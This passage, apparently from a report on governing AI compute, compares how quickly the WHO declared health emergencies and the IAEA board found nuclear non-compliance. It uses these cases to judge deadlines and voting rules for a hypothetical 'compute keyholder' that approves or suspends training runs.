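The WHO announced on 23 March 2014 that Ebola had broken out in Guinea. CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show* describes internal emails and memos, later obtained by the Associated Press, that show what staff knew in the following months. A 25 March memo to the WHO's Africa director reported that the virus had never appeared in Guinea before, that health workers were dying, and that reports of infections had come from Liberia and Sierra Leone. In early April a WHO spokesman told reporters that the outbreak was no different from earlier ones.

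By mid-April at least 100 people had died in Guinea. Jean-Bosco Ndihokubwayo, an Ebola expert in the WHO's Africa office, wrote to Geneva that many health workers at a hospital in the capital had been exposed to the virus. He called the known cases "the tip of an iceberg" and asked for half a dozen experienced responders. Another official, Stella Chungong, called for a drastic change of course. On 17 April the WHO raised the outbreak to grade 2 on its internal three-grade scale. The grade determines how many staff and how much money the WHO commits, and has no legal connection with a PHEIC.

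Reported cases then fell, and by mid-May several aid organizations had moved their staff elsewhere. The fall was misleading because many sick people were avoiding the treatment centres. In early June the epidemic surpassed the previous largest Ebola outbreak, which infected 425 people in Uganda in 2000.

On 4 June Lucien Manga, a WHO scientist, told Sylvie Briand, head of the epidemic diseases department in Geneva, that senior staff in Africa proposed declaring an international emergency. Briand replied the next day that a declaration would not help control the disease and might harm the countries concerned. On 10 June she, her superior Keiji Fukuda and others wrote to the director-general, Margaret Chan. They expected cases in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau soon, but warned that declaring an emergency, or even convening the committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act".

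Chan raised the outbreak to grade 3 in late July. On 30 July Joanne Liu, the president of the medical charity Doctors Without Borders, told her that she had the authority to declare an emergency and needed to use it. The Emergency Committee met on 6 and 7 August and agreed unanimously that the outbreak was an emergency, and Chan declared one on 8 August. By then, 138 days had passed since the first announcement and 65 since the proposal from Africa, and nearly 1,000 people had died.

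The officials gave three main reasons for waiting: a declaration could anger the African governments, damage their economies, and interfere with the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca in October. Briand later defended the decision on economic grounds, saying a declaration was "sort of a death warrant" for a developing country.

Guinea's health ministry made the evidence harder to interpret by sharing only confirmed cases, not suspected or probable ones. Pierre Formenty, a WHO Ebola expert, wrote in a trip report that the aim was to reassure foreigners who worked in the mines. The Guinean government denied ever trying to hide the scale of the outbreak.

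The WHO responded to the leak by saying that people often confuse a declaration with the organization's operational response, which it called strong. In that reply, it did not contest the political reasons given in the emails.

Article 12 did not require this wait. If Chan had told the three governments in June that she saw an emergency, an objection could have delayed her by 48 hours before the committee took up the question. Apparently she did not open that consultation, so the 48-hour period never began. Her advisers expected governments to object and took this into account in advance, which delayed the decision by eight weeks. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone were among the poorest countries in the region and had no veto.

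### The verdict on the WHO and the defence

The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, a group of outside experts that Chan appointed at the request of the WHO's governing board, reported in 2015. It found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration. The panel wrote that such a decision takes independence and courage, and that both had been missing in the early months. The causes it listed included unreliable data, warnings that senior leaders did not receive or did not take seriously, worries about challenging governments, and memories of the criticism that had followed an earlier swine flu declaration.

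The panel also blamed governments. More than 40 countries restricted travel or trade beyond what the WHO had recommended. This punished the affected countries for reporting the disease and made the officials' fears about a declaration look reasonable. The panel proposed an intermediate alert, a list of experts cleared in advance, and mandatory timelines for quick decisions. The only time limit in Article 12 is still the one from the 2005 text, 48 hours for disagreements with the affected state.

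Some scholars have judged the WHO less harshly. The political scientist Adam Kamradt-Scott argues that its main task has always been to coordinate and to help governments that ask for it. In earlier Ebola outbreaks it had sent between two and five experts on average, but by mid-April 2014 it was coordinating about 65 foreign specialists in Guinea. The roughly two dozen outbreaks before 2014 had infected about 2,200 people in total, and doctors had contained them with basic hygiene and isolation. Pierre Rollin, an Ebola specialist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came back from Guinea in May believing that cases had peaked. The WHO was also short of money. Its outbreak department had shrunk by about 20 percent in 2013, and in 2014 it was also dealing with polio and the respiratory disease MERS.

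These points largely excuse the decisions of April and May. They are a weaker excuse for the decisions of June, when the epidemic was already the largest on record, had reached three countries, and looked likely to reach three more. Budget cuts can explain why the WHO sent too few doctors, but issuing a declaration costs almost nothing.

### What an earlier declaration would have changed

Large offers of help came after 8 August. The United States ordered up to 3,000 troops to West Africa and promised more than a dozen 100-bed field hospitals. Britain and France pledged clinics, China sent a laboratory team of 59, and Cuba sent more than 400 health workers. Matthieu Kamwa, a former WHO doctor, told the Associated Press that sounding the alarm sooner would have saved lives.

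The declaration may not have brought the help that followed it. An air passenger had already carried the disease to Nigeria in late July, which alarmed governments far from West Africa, and the American deployment came more than five weeks after the declaration. Bruce Aylward, who led the WHO's Ebola response, thought the declaration had mainly led other countries to restrict travel.

If cases doubled every 24 days and a declaration on 10 June would have brought the same help 59 days sooner, responders would have faced an epidemic smaller by a factor of roughly 5.5 (2^(59/24)). If governments would have waited until the disease threatened their own citizens anyway, an earlier declaration would have gained nothing. The evidence from 2014 is not enough to determine where the actual gain would have fallen between these two estimates, and later cases give some reason to doubt how much a declaration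 achieves by itself.

### Swine flu, Congo, COVID-19 and mpox

On 18 April 2009 the United States notified the WHO of human infections with a new strain of H1N1 influenza, or swine flu. A week later, on 25 April, Chan convened the first Emergency Committee and declared the first PHEIC. In June the WHO declared a pandemic under a separate scale, which triggered some governments' contracts to buy vaccine. The virus turned out to be mild for most people, and critics accused the WHO of overreacting. Journalists reported that some of its advisers had ties to vaccine manufacturers.

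The April decision was reasonable given what was known at the time, when Mexico was reporting severe illness and deaths, but it was still criticized. One official makes these decisions and takes all the blame for them, and in the panel's view the criticism made the WHO more hesitant over Ebola five years later.

Past criticism does not fully explain the WHO's timing. Its failures in 2014 gave it strong reason to declare early, yet it took even longer to declare an emergency in the next large Ebola epidemic. Congo declared an outbreak in its north-east on 1 August 2018. The Emergency Committee advised against a PHEIC in October 2018, in April 2019 and again in June 2019, when the disease had already crossed into Uganda. In June its acting chair said there was nothing to gain from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose. On 17 July, 350 days after Congo declared the outbreak and three days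 after the city of Goma confirmed its first case, the committee changed its advice and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the emergency.

In June 2019 the committee argued much as Briand had in June 2014. Both considered whether a declaration would help, although the definition of a PHEIC covers only the event itself. The rules for a compute keyholder would need to say whether the official must judge the event or whether acting would help, because an official who may weigh the consequences of acting can nearly always find a respectable reason to wait.

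COVID-19 first affected a great power, China. On 31 December 2019 the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split almost evenly. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency and complained that the choice was all or nothing. Tedros did not declare one then. He met President Xi Jinping in Beijing on 28 January, reconvened the committee on 30 January and, with its support, declared an emergency that day.

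Eight days passed between the first meeting and the declaration. It is uncertain how much of that delay was due to China's influence, because evidence of person-to-person spread outside China also grew during the week. Since the committee was divided, Tedros could have declared an emergency on 23 January and defended the decision, so the wait was at least partly a choice. Eight days is short compared with the delays in 2014 and 2019, but far longer than a keyholder would have to stop a suspicious training run. Many governments did little in response to the declaration, and the independent panel that reviewed the pandemic in 2021 called February 2020 a lost month.

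In 2022 Tedros went against his advisers for the first time. Britain had notified the WHO on 7 May of a case of mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, and the virus soon spread through dozens of countries where it was normally rare. The committee opposed a declaration by eleven to three on 23 June, and Tedros accepted its advice. When it met again on 21 July, nine members were against and six in favour. Tedros declared an emergency two days later. The committee has no veto in law or in practice, but its advice in June contributed to a month's delay.

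### The declaration of May 2026

The alert on 5 May 2026 concerned an unknown illness that was killing people in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining area in the Congolese province of Ituri, where four health workers had died within four days. The WHO (2026) described the investigation in its first outbreak notice. A local laboratory tested 20 samples for Ebola and found nothing, because its standard test did not detect Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the virus behind most Ebola epidemics. On 15 May the national laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed Bundibugyo in eight samples. Uganda confirmed an imported case the same day and a second one on 16 May, both in its capital, Kampala.

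Tedros declared a PHEIC on the night of 16 to 17 May, after consulting the health ministers of both countries. The WHO statement announcing it, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), gives his reasons. Ituri had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than reported. The virus had already crossed a border, and no approved vaccine or treatment existed. He also decided that the event was not a pandemic emergency.

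Tedros was the first director-general to declare a PHEIC before convening an Emergency Committee, he said in remarks that the WHO (2026) published on 20 May. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him on both points. A director-general must have the committee's views before issuing formal recommendations, so Tedros had included provisional advice to governments in his declaration. The formal recommendations followed on 22 May, five days after the declaration, according to the WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

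**The power to act first predates the 2024 amendments.** The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows what the amendments added to and removed from the regulations. In the paragraph Tedros relied on, the only change was to replace "arises" with "is occurring" in the description of an event in a state's territory. Under both versions, if the affected state agrees that there is an emergency, the director-general needs the committee's views only on what to recommend. Chan could have used the same paragraph in 2014 if Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had agreed.

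A lawyer could still object that another paragraph requires the director-general to consider the committee's advice when deciding whether an emergency exists, which he cannot do before the committee has met. Tedros did not mention such advice when he listed what he had considered. The committee agreed two days later, so there was little reason to pursue the objection.

A more important limit is that the shortcut requires the affected state's consent. Congo and Uganda consented, but if either had refused, Tedros would have had to wait up to 48 hours and then hear the committee before deciding. The WHO's fastest procedure is therefore unavailable when the affected state wants delay, which is when a keyholder would most need to act quickly.

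**The virus had probably spread unnoticed for about two months.** In its first notice, the WHO reported a four-week gap between the first known patient's symptoms and laboratory confirmation, although the dates it gave are only about three weeks apart. That patient was not the first. By 20 May WHO experts knew of a suspected death on 20 April and thought the outbreak had begun a couple of months earlier, according to Chronicle.lu's *Ebola likely circulating in Congo for 2 months* (2026), a Reuters report. Medical staff had also lost time because they did not at first send samples for more tests after the negative results.

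Genetic evidence gives a better estimate. A virus gathers mutations as it spreads, so scientists can compare samples to estimate when their last common ancestor lived. *Ebolaviruses, transmission and Bundibugyo* (Pačes and Liegertová, 2026) summarises an analysis by Congo's national biomedical research institute and its partners, which started from 139 virus genomes. The analysis dated the common ancestor to mid-March, with a range from roughly February to April.

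The WHO's Africa director, Mohamed Janabi, said in August that the outbreak had begun in February, according to Semafor's *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says* (2026). That date is at the early end of the range. The outbreak could have started even earlier if the first chains of infection died out before anyone took a sample. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* adds that four earlier clusters of haemorrhagic fever in the region remain unexplained and need fresh analysis.

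The same genetic analysis estimated that cases doubled every 11.7 days. The table shows the growth in cases during each stage before the declaration, with 15 March as the start and the rate assumed to be constant.

| Stage | Days | Cases multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-March to the alert on 5 May | 51 | about 20 |
| Alert to laboratory confirmation on 15 May | 10 | 1.8 |
| Confirmation to declaration on 17 May | 2 | 1.1 |

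The doubling time is uncertain, plausibly 6.8 to 17.5 days, and early growth is rarely so steady. But at any reasonable figure, the two days spent deciding mattered less than the weeks before them. Even an instant declaration on 15 May would have spared responders only about a tenth of the growth in cases they faced two days later.

The epidemic kept growing after the declaration. By 17 November Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to the WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and Tedros extended the emergency the next day. Rising insecurity was the greatest obstacle to the response. Of the 720 deaths reported in the previous three weeks, 452 had occurred outside treatment centres.

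The same declaration covered Uganda, which had controlled its outbreak by late summer. The WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) noted in August that Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July. Uganda found its first known cases in Kampala hospitals, while Congo had to trace two months of hidden infections in a war zone. This suggests that early detection and access to patients mattered more than the date of the declaration, though a slower declaration might still have made things worse in both countries.

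In a compute keyholder's time budget, this case corresponds to a small d and a very large D and E. Even if a director-general decides in two days, two months without a working test, or roads that health workers cannot safely use, will still delay the response.

### Decision times

The table shows the time from the first official report, announcement or confirmation to the declaration. In the slower cases, some of that time was spent gathering evidence, so the figures are upper limits on the time spent deciding. The table also omits outbreaks that never led to a declaration, including three such outbreaks that the committee considered between 2009 and 2024: MERS, yellow fever, and an Ebola outbreak in western Congo in 2018.

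For the seven declarations with a clear starting date, the median time from that date to the declaration was 77 days. Two of the seven came within the 14 days that a keyholder might be given to approve a planned training run, and none came close to the six hours it might be given for a suspension. The regulations set no deadline for the director-general in any of these cases, so the figures show how long officials took when they were free to wait.

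| Emergency | Count starts with | Declared | Days | Committee's advice before the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | US notification, 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 | In favour |
| Polio | No single starting date | 5 May 2014 | n/a | In favour |
| Ebola, West Africa | WHO announcement, 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 | In favour, unanimous |
| Zika | Brazil's national emergency, 11 November 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 82 | In favour |
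| Ebola, north-eastern Congo | Congo's declaration of an outbreak, 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 | Against three times, then in favour |
| COVID-19 | WHO learns of the Wuhan cluster, 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 | Split, then in favour |
| Mpox | British notification, 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 | Against, 11 to 3 and then 9 to 6 |
| Mpox, new strain | No single starting date | 14 August 2024 | n/a | In favour, unanimous |
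| Ebola (Bundibugyo), Congo and Uganda | Laboratory confirmation, 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 | None; agreed two days afterwards |

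## Violations found by a vote of states: the International Atomic Energy Agency

At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), only the governing board of 35 states can declare a violation, and no state has a veto. The Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites in states that have given up nuclear weapons, mostly under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), to check that they are not diverting nuclear material to make such weapons. Each of these states signs an inspection agreement, called a safeguards agreement, and the board makes a non-compliance finding if it decides that the state has broken it. The IAEA's work is closer to a compute keyholder's than the WHO's is, because a government may be deliberately hiding what the inspectors are looking for. The board has sometimes made a finding the day after it received a report, but it once waited almost two years.

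### Article XII.C

One paragraph of the Agency's founding Statute, Article XII.C, sets out the procedure:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the director-general.
2. The director-general passes the report to the board.
3. The board decides whether non-compliance has occurred and, if so, calls on the state to correct it.
4. The board reports the non-compliance to all member states, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
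5. If the state still does not correct it, the board may cut off the Agency's assistance, ask for materials and equipment back, or suspend the state's membership rights.

These penalties are weak. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions or authorize force, so an accused state has most reason to fear being reported to the Council.

The Statute calls for prompt action but sets no deadlines. The director-general must pass on the report "thereupon", the state must correct the breach "forthwith", and the board may impose penalties after "a reasonable time". The Statute also leaves non-compliance undefined, and the member states have never agreed on a definition. Trevor Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, points out in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015) that the secretariat's glossary defines the term circularly, as a violation of a safeguards agreement.

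In practice, a report goes through more people than the Statute suggests. An inspector tells a section head, and the matter then goes to the deputy director-general for safeguards, who judges whether it is serious enough for the director-general. Most problems are minor and go no further. In North Korea, inspectors first found a 60-gram discrepancy between the actual and declared amounts of nuclear material, which was below the Agency's technical threshold of 100 grams. After much debate, the staff told the director-general anyway because they suspected there was more. The director-general can then write to the government, summon its ambassador or visit its capital before telling the board anything.

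Under the Statute, the board "shall" report non-compliance, but under paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement, it "may" report a state when inspectors are "not able to verify" that all its nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. The board can therefore report a state without proving that anyone diverted material, though it must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the board. In November 2003 the Agency's lawyers concluded that even after a finding, the board could choose whether to tell the Security Council. Opponents of that reading argue that the Statute binds the board regardless of any individual agreement.

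The board meets about five times a year. If the meetings were evenly spaced, a matter arising on a random day would wait five weeks on average for the next one, so an urgent case needs a special session. Members prefer to agree without a vote. When they do vote on a finding, a simple majority is enough, not counting abstentions.

### North Korea, 1992 to 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and had 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but took more than six years. Inspectors first visited from 25 May to 7 June 1992, and their analysis of North Korea's plutonium soon contradicted the history the government had declared. They suspected that two undeclared sites held waste from making more plutonium.

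The director-general, Hans Blix, at first avoided a confrontation by asking for "visits" to the two sites, a milder word than inspections. In February 1993, after North Korea refused, he demanded a special inspection, a rarely used kind that goes beyond the usual sites and schedule. American officials showed the board satellite pictures at a closed meeting on 22 February, the first time a government had shared intelligence with the board. Brazil, China, India and Russia had opposed the demand, but on 25 February the board unanimously called on North Korea to give access. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

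Blix reported non-compliance on 31 March. The next day the board made its finding by 28 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions, and on 6 April it told the Security Council. The board could decide this fast because it had settled the test in February. Members had to agree only on whether North Korea had let the inspectors in, and no longer on how much plutonium it had made. A compute keyholder could likewise decide in advance that a refused inspection is enough to stop a licence.

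The Council responded more slowly and mildly. It issued a short statement on 8 April and passed a resolution on 11 May. Because China opposed a demand, the resolution only "called upon" North Korea to comply. China had been one of two members to vote against the finding in Vienna, where it was outvoted, but it had a veto in New York, so the other members had to accept its wording.

In June 1994 North Korea unloaded fuel from its main reactor in a way that obstructed the inspectors. The board suspended most technical aid, and North Korea left the Agency three days later. A deal with the United States that year froze the main facilities, but it broke down in 2002. The board reported North Korea to the Council again in February 2003, and the Council could not agree on a response. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later, more than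 thirteen years after the board's finding.

### Iran, 2003 to 2006

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Iran agreed to let inspectors visit in October but put them off until February 2003. On 6 June Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix, reported to the board in writing that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and facilities.

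Inspectors spent most of the following months establishing the facts, and Iran made this harder. Kofi Annan (2006), in *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General*, forwarded the Agency's file on Iran to the Security Council. According to the inspectors' reports in that file, Iran kept them out of a workshop in Tehran in February 2003 and refused to let them take samples there in March. When they took samples in August, they found that Iran had renovated one of the buildings, which complicated their investigation. Iran had said that it had never used nuclear material to test centrifuges, which enrich uranium to fuel reactors or, at much higher levels of enrichment, to make bombs. In October it admitted that it had run such tests in the workshop.

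By 10 November ElBaradei could report that Iran had concealed many of its activities, "with resultant breaches of its obligation to comply". He avoided the word "non-compliance". American officials wanted him to use it because they believed the board would then have to report Iran to the Council. The Agency's lawyers advised him that "breach" meant the same thing and that he could choose his words.

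The board met later that month and made no finding. France, Germany and the United Kingdom had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and accept stricter inspections, and had told it that the board could settle the matter if Iran kept its promises. Iran resumed making and testing centrifuges in mid-2004. That November the three governments negotiated another suspension, this time on condition that they would not support reporting Iran to the Council. ElBaradei sent the board no written report on Iran in the first half of 2005, apparently to give the agreement time to work. The agreement collapsed that summer after Iran elected Mahmoud Ahmadinejad president and his government resumed processing uranium.

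On 24 September 2005 the board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. ElBaradei's latest report contained no dramatic new evidence. The breaches it described dated from before October 2003, and he had reported breaches from the same period almost two years earlier. The main change was that the Europeans had lost patience.

Even then the board did not report Iran. China and Russia thought the Agency could resolve the case alone, so the Europeans dropped the report to the Security Council from their draft. ElBaradei called the pause a "window of opportunity" for talks, according to UN News' *UN body finds Iran's nuclear treaty breaches within Security Council competence*. In November the board waited again, to see whether Iran would accept a Russian offer to enrich uranium jointly in Russia. Iran turned the offer down and began removing the Agency's seals from its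 enrichment equipment on 10 January 2006. At a special session on 4 February, the board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran. That was 133 days after the finding but only 25 days after Iran began removing the seals.

Five more members voted in favour in February than in September. Some of the change may be due to turnover, since part of the board changes every autumn. But China and Russia, which could both veto Council action, moved from abstaining to voting in favour. The Council demanded in July 2006 that Iran suspend enrichment and imposed sanctions in December, 15 months after the finding. Iran had stopped accepting the stricter inspections as soon as the board reported it to the Council, so inspectors lost that access just as the Council took up the case.

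### Syria, South Korea and Egypt

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The United States waited until April 2008 to tell the Agency that it believed the building had been a nuclear reactor. ElBaradei told the board on 2 June, and inspectors visited later that month. By then Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building, but the inspectors' samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria refused further visits to the site, and Israel refused to explain why it had suspected a reactor.

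Evidence and politics are hard to separate in the Syrian case. Olli Heinonen, the Agency's head of safeguards, favoured a special inspection like the one Blix had demanded in North Korea. ElBaradei thought there was no clear legal basis for one, which Findlay finds odd given the evidence inspectors already had. ElBaradei also suspected that Western governments were being lenient with Syria to draw it away from Iran. Yukiya Amano succeeded ElBaradei in December 2009. An adviser to the British prime minister told Amano that he "cannot slay too many dragons at once", which implied that the Iran case should come first.

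On 24 May 2011 Amano reported that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor". Sixteen days later the board adopted a resolution that both found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Council. The vote was 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, and China and Russia voted against. Russia argued that a site that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. By late 2015 the Council had still not acted.

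South Korea told the Agency in August 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000. Inspectors learned of further undeclared work, including an experiment to separate plutonium in the early 1980s. South Korea had refused the Agency's requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003. ElBaradei reported on 11 November 2004 that these failures were "a matter of serious concern". The board discussed the report that month but made no finding of a violation. Its chair closed the discussion with a statement that repeated the concern and noted that the amounts were small.

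The board treated Egypt the same way in 2005. Agency staff had noticed that Egyptian scientists were publishing work on materials Egypt had never declared, some of it up to 40 years old. ElBaradei, himself an Egyptian, blamed poor oversight and neglect and said nothing pointed to a weapons programme.

In the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*, Peter Jenkins, Britain's governor on the board during these debates, explains the two outcomes. The members asked whether each breach had implications for international peace and security. In South Korea's case, they accepted that the government had not known about the experiments, and they saw no sign that it wanted weapons. Jenkins thinks a formal finding would still have been useful because it would have set a low threshold for later cases. Pierre Goldschmidt, Heinonen's predecessor as head of safeguards, called the decision an unfortunate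 precedent, made partly for political reasons. The United States had wanted any breach by Iran reported straight to the Council but argued that the breach by its ally South Korea was not worth reporting.

An earlier case makes the difference in treatment clearer. In 1992 Romania's new government told the Agency that the communist regime before it had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium. Blix reported this to the board on 16 June, and the next day the chair announced that the board considered it non-compliance and would tell the Council "for information purposes". The quantity was tiny, as in South Korea. But the finding embarrassed nobody in power, because the Romanian government had asked for the inspection itself and, according to ElBaradei, wanted to discredit the old regime.

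Libya's case was almost as easy. Muammar Gaddafi's government renounced its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003. In March 2004 the board found Libya in non-compliance and again reported its finding to the Security Council for information only. That wording reassured Libya that the report was not an invitation to attack it, and showed Iran that cooperation had benefits. The only other state the board has found in non-compliance is Iraq, in 1991. The Security Council was already overseeing Iraq's disarmament after the Gulf War, so it did not need the board's finding to act.

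### Iran, 2025 to 2026

The board found Iran in non-compliance a second time on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* confirms the date. The case concerned uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared, and Iran had failed to cooperate with the investigation. Western officials suspect the traces came from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003. The Agency had circulated a comprehensive report on 31 May, twelve days before the vote.

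Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, as Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) notes, and the United States joined in later that month. The timing doesn't show that the finding caused the attack, since an operation of that size takes much longer than a day to prepare. But the board had little control over what followed. Its resolution had left open when to refer Iran to the Security Council, and Israel attacked before the board had settled that question.

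The board reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, 454 days after the finding. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). China, Russia and Niger voted against. Another member could not vote because it had not paid its dues (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*).

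Iran's allies probably did not cause most of this delay. They cast only three votes against the finding in June 2025, and a similar majority could have reported Iran at any time. Britain, France, Germany and the United States, which proposed the 2026 resolution, had been considering the move since the finding. They had little to gain from reporting Iran, because China and Russia could veto new sanctions and the older UN sanctions had already returned in September 2025 through a separate process. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organization, called the 2026 resolution "an exercise in futility".

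During those 454 days, the Agency lost track of material far more dangerous than the old traces. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short step from the 90 percent used in weapons. Rafael Grossi, the current director-general, has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors have not been able to check it since June 2025. Iran says the strikes and the war that began in February 2026 make safe inspections impossible. The claim may be partly true, but it is also convenient for Iran, and the board cannot test it without sending inspectors.

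### How much of the time was politics

The report that set out the breaches is a reasonable starting point for measuring the board's decision time, so the table shows the time before and after it separately.

| Finding | Gathering evidence | From report to finding | Vote (for, against, abstaining) | From finding to Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993 | 310 days from the first inspection | 1 day | 28, 2, 4 | 5 days |
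| Iran, 2005 | 157 days from the first written report | 684 days | 22, 1, 12 | 133 days |
| Syria, 2011 | 1,086 days from the first briefing of the board | 16 days | 17, 6, 11 | Same resolution |
| Iran, 2025 | Several years | 12 days | 19, 3, 11 | 454 days |

The figure of 684 days for Iran assumes that the November 2003 report was sufficient for a finding. Iran's defenders could start the count at the report of 2 September 2005, which would reduce the decision time to 22 days and count the rest as time spent gathering evidence. The inspectors learned more between the two reports, including that Iran had left out some of its centrifuge research. But the board based its finding mainly on the earlier concealment, and it had postponed a finding each time the Europeans reached a deal with Iran, so most of the 684 days were political delay. The periods of 133 and 454 days are clearer examples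 of political delay, because the board had already decided that Iran was in breach.

Politics also accounts for some of the time spent gathering evidence. In Syria's case, the United States held back what it knew for months, and the Agency's leaders chose not to demand a special inspection. The accused states also gained time by refusing access, as the upstream government did in the river commission example. Counting the time to a decision from the inspectors' report is fair only if their superiors let them investigate and report freely.

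In the three cases other than Iran's in 2005, the board took between one and sixteen days to act on the decisive report. The decisions on North Korea and on Iran in 2025 would have met a 14-day deadline for approving a planned training run, and the decision on Syria would have missed it by two days. All three would have been far too slow for a suspension required within six hours.

**The voting rule also affected the outcome.** The resolution on Syria passed with 17 votes, fewer than half of the board's 35 members. Under k-of-n approval, only approvals count, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and a threshold of 18 of 35 would have blocked the resolution by one vote. If two-thirds of all members (24 of 35) had been required, only the North Korean finding in the table would have passed. The 2006 report on Iran would have passed with 27 votes, and the 2026 report would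 have failed by one. Under unanimity, none of these resolutions would have passed. This comparison probably overstates the number of failures, because governments might have campaigned harder for votes under a stricter rule, though that would have taken time.

Votes in favor of finding a violation fell from 28 in 1993 to 17 in 2011, then recovered slightly. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, attributes the decline up to 2011 largely to a growing split between Western states and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries. He also suggests that technically complex cases and ambiguous evidence lead some governments to abstain. A keyholder's board would face both problems, since many members would have no experts of their own to judge what a cluster was doing.

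### The dispute over delay

In 2009 the International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament, a panel set up by Australia and Japan, criticized the board's handling of Iran. It said worries about the consequences had delayed the finding by three years, "with significant risk to the integrity and credibility" of the Agency's procedures. It wanted the Agency to apply technical criteria consistently and leave the political consequences to the Security Council. It also thought the Agency had set the standard of proof too high, since the safeguards agreements let the board act when inspectors cannot rule out diversion.

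Jenkins disputed the figure first. The board acted less than two years after its November 2003 meeting, when it first had a report of clear breaches. Counting from the opposition group's announcement in August 2002 gives a little over three years, but that includes the months when nobody outside Iran knew whether the claims were true.

Jenkins mainly argues that the delay was deliberate and useful. Almost all the board's members were content to delay a finding in November 2003 because Iran had offered to suspend enrichment and accept stricter inspections in return. An immediate finding would have lost that offer. He adds that governments instruct their representatives on both the board and the Security Council, so it makes little sense to forbid political judgement on the board but expect it on the Council.

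Jenkins was defending decisions he had helped make, but later events partly support him. Iran suspended much of its enrichment work for long periods during the talks, and inspectors checked the suspension. The extra time also helped persuade China and Russia before the case reached the Security Council, where either could have blocked it. But the talks failed, and Iran kept its enrichment programme. No one can know whether an earlier finding would have stopped the programme or driven Iran out of the NPT, as ElBaradei feared.

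The commission's proposal would work best in plain cases, such as North Korea's refusal to admit inspectors, but other cases would still require judgement. Jenkins points out that "not able to verify" can mean either that a state has blocked the inspectors or that they have looked and still cannot be sure. Inspectors could easily be unsure about a state that had done nothing wrong. In 1981 the Agency told the board that it could no longer verify the use of fuel at one reactor in India and one in Pakistan, but said it was not alleging a breach. Both governments accepted more inspection measures, and the problem was largely solved within nine months. A "not able to verify" category would let a compute keyholder withhold a licence because it could not see what a cluster was doing, without first accusing a government of cheating.

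**Giving the decision to the director-general might not have made it faster.** Jenkins rejects this option, although a director-general should in principle be more neutral than a board of governments. In the weeks before the September 2005 vote, ElBaradei openly tried to dissuade the members from making a finding against Iran. Jenkins thinks Iran would most likely have escaped a finding if the decision had been ElBaradei's alone. ElBaradei had been unable to prevent the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and his sympathizers say he wanted to leave time for diplomacy and avoid another war.

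ElBaradei's reluctance is better evidence about him than about the office he held. Amano, with the same powers, approved a blunt assessment of Syria about eighteen months after taking over. At the WHO, too, the same power to declare an emergency led to a decision within two days in one case and a wait of months in others. Letting a single official decide saves the time that governments need to agree, but a cautious official can hold up a decision that most governments would support.

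Findlay goes further than Jenkins and argues that nobody can make the process automatic, whereas Goldschmidt has proposed automatic consequences. Findlay notes that no two cases have been alike and none has followed the simple path in the Statute. Defining a violation would settle the obvious cases, which need a definition least, but governments would still argue over how it applied to the ambiguous ones. He also thinks the board is the right place for political judgement, because its members know far more about nuclear inspections than their colleagues on the Security Council. He does want the board to report every finding to the Council, at least for information, so that even minor breaches have some consequence.

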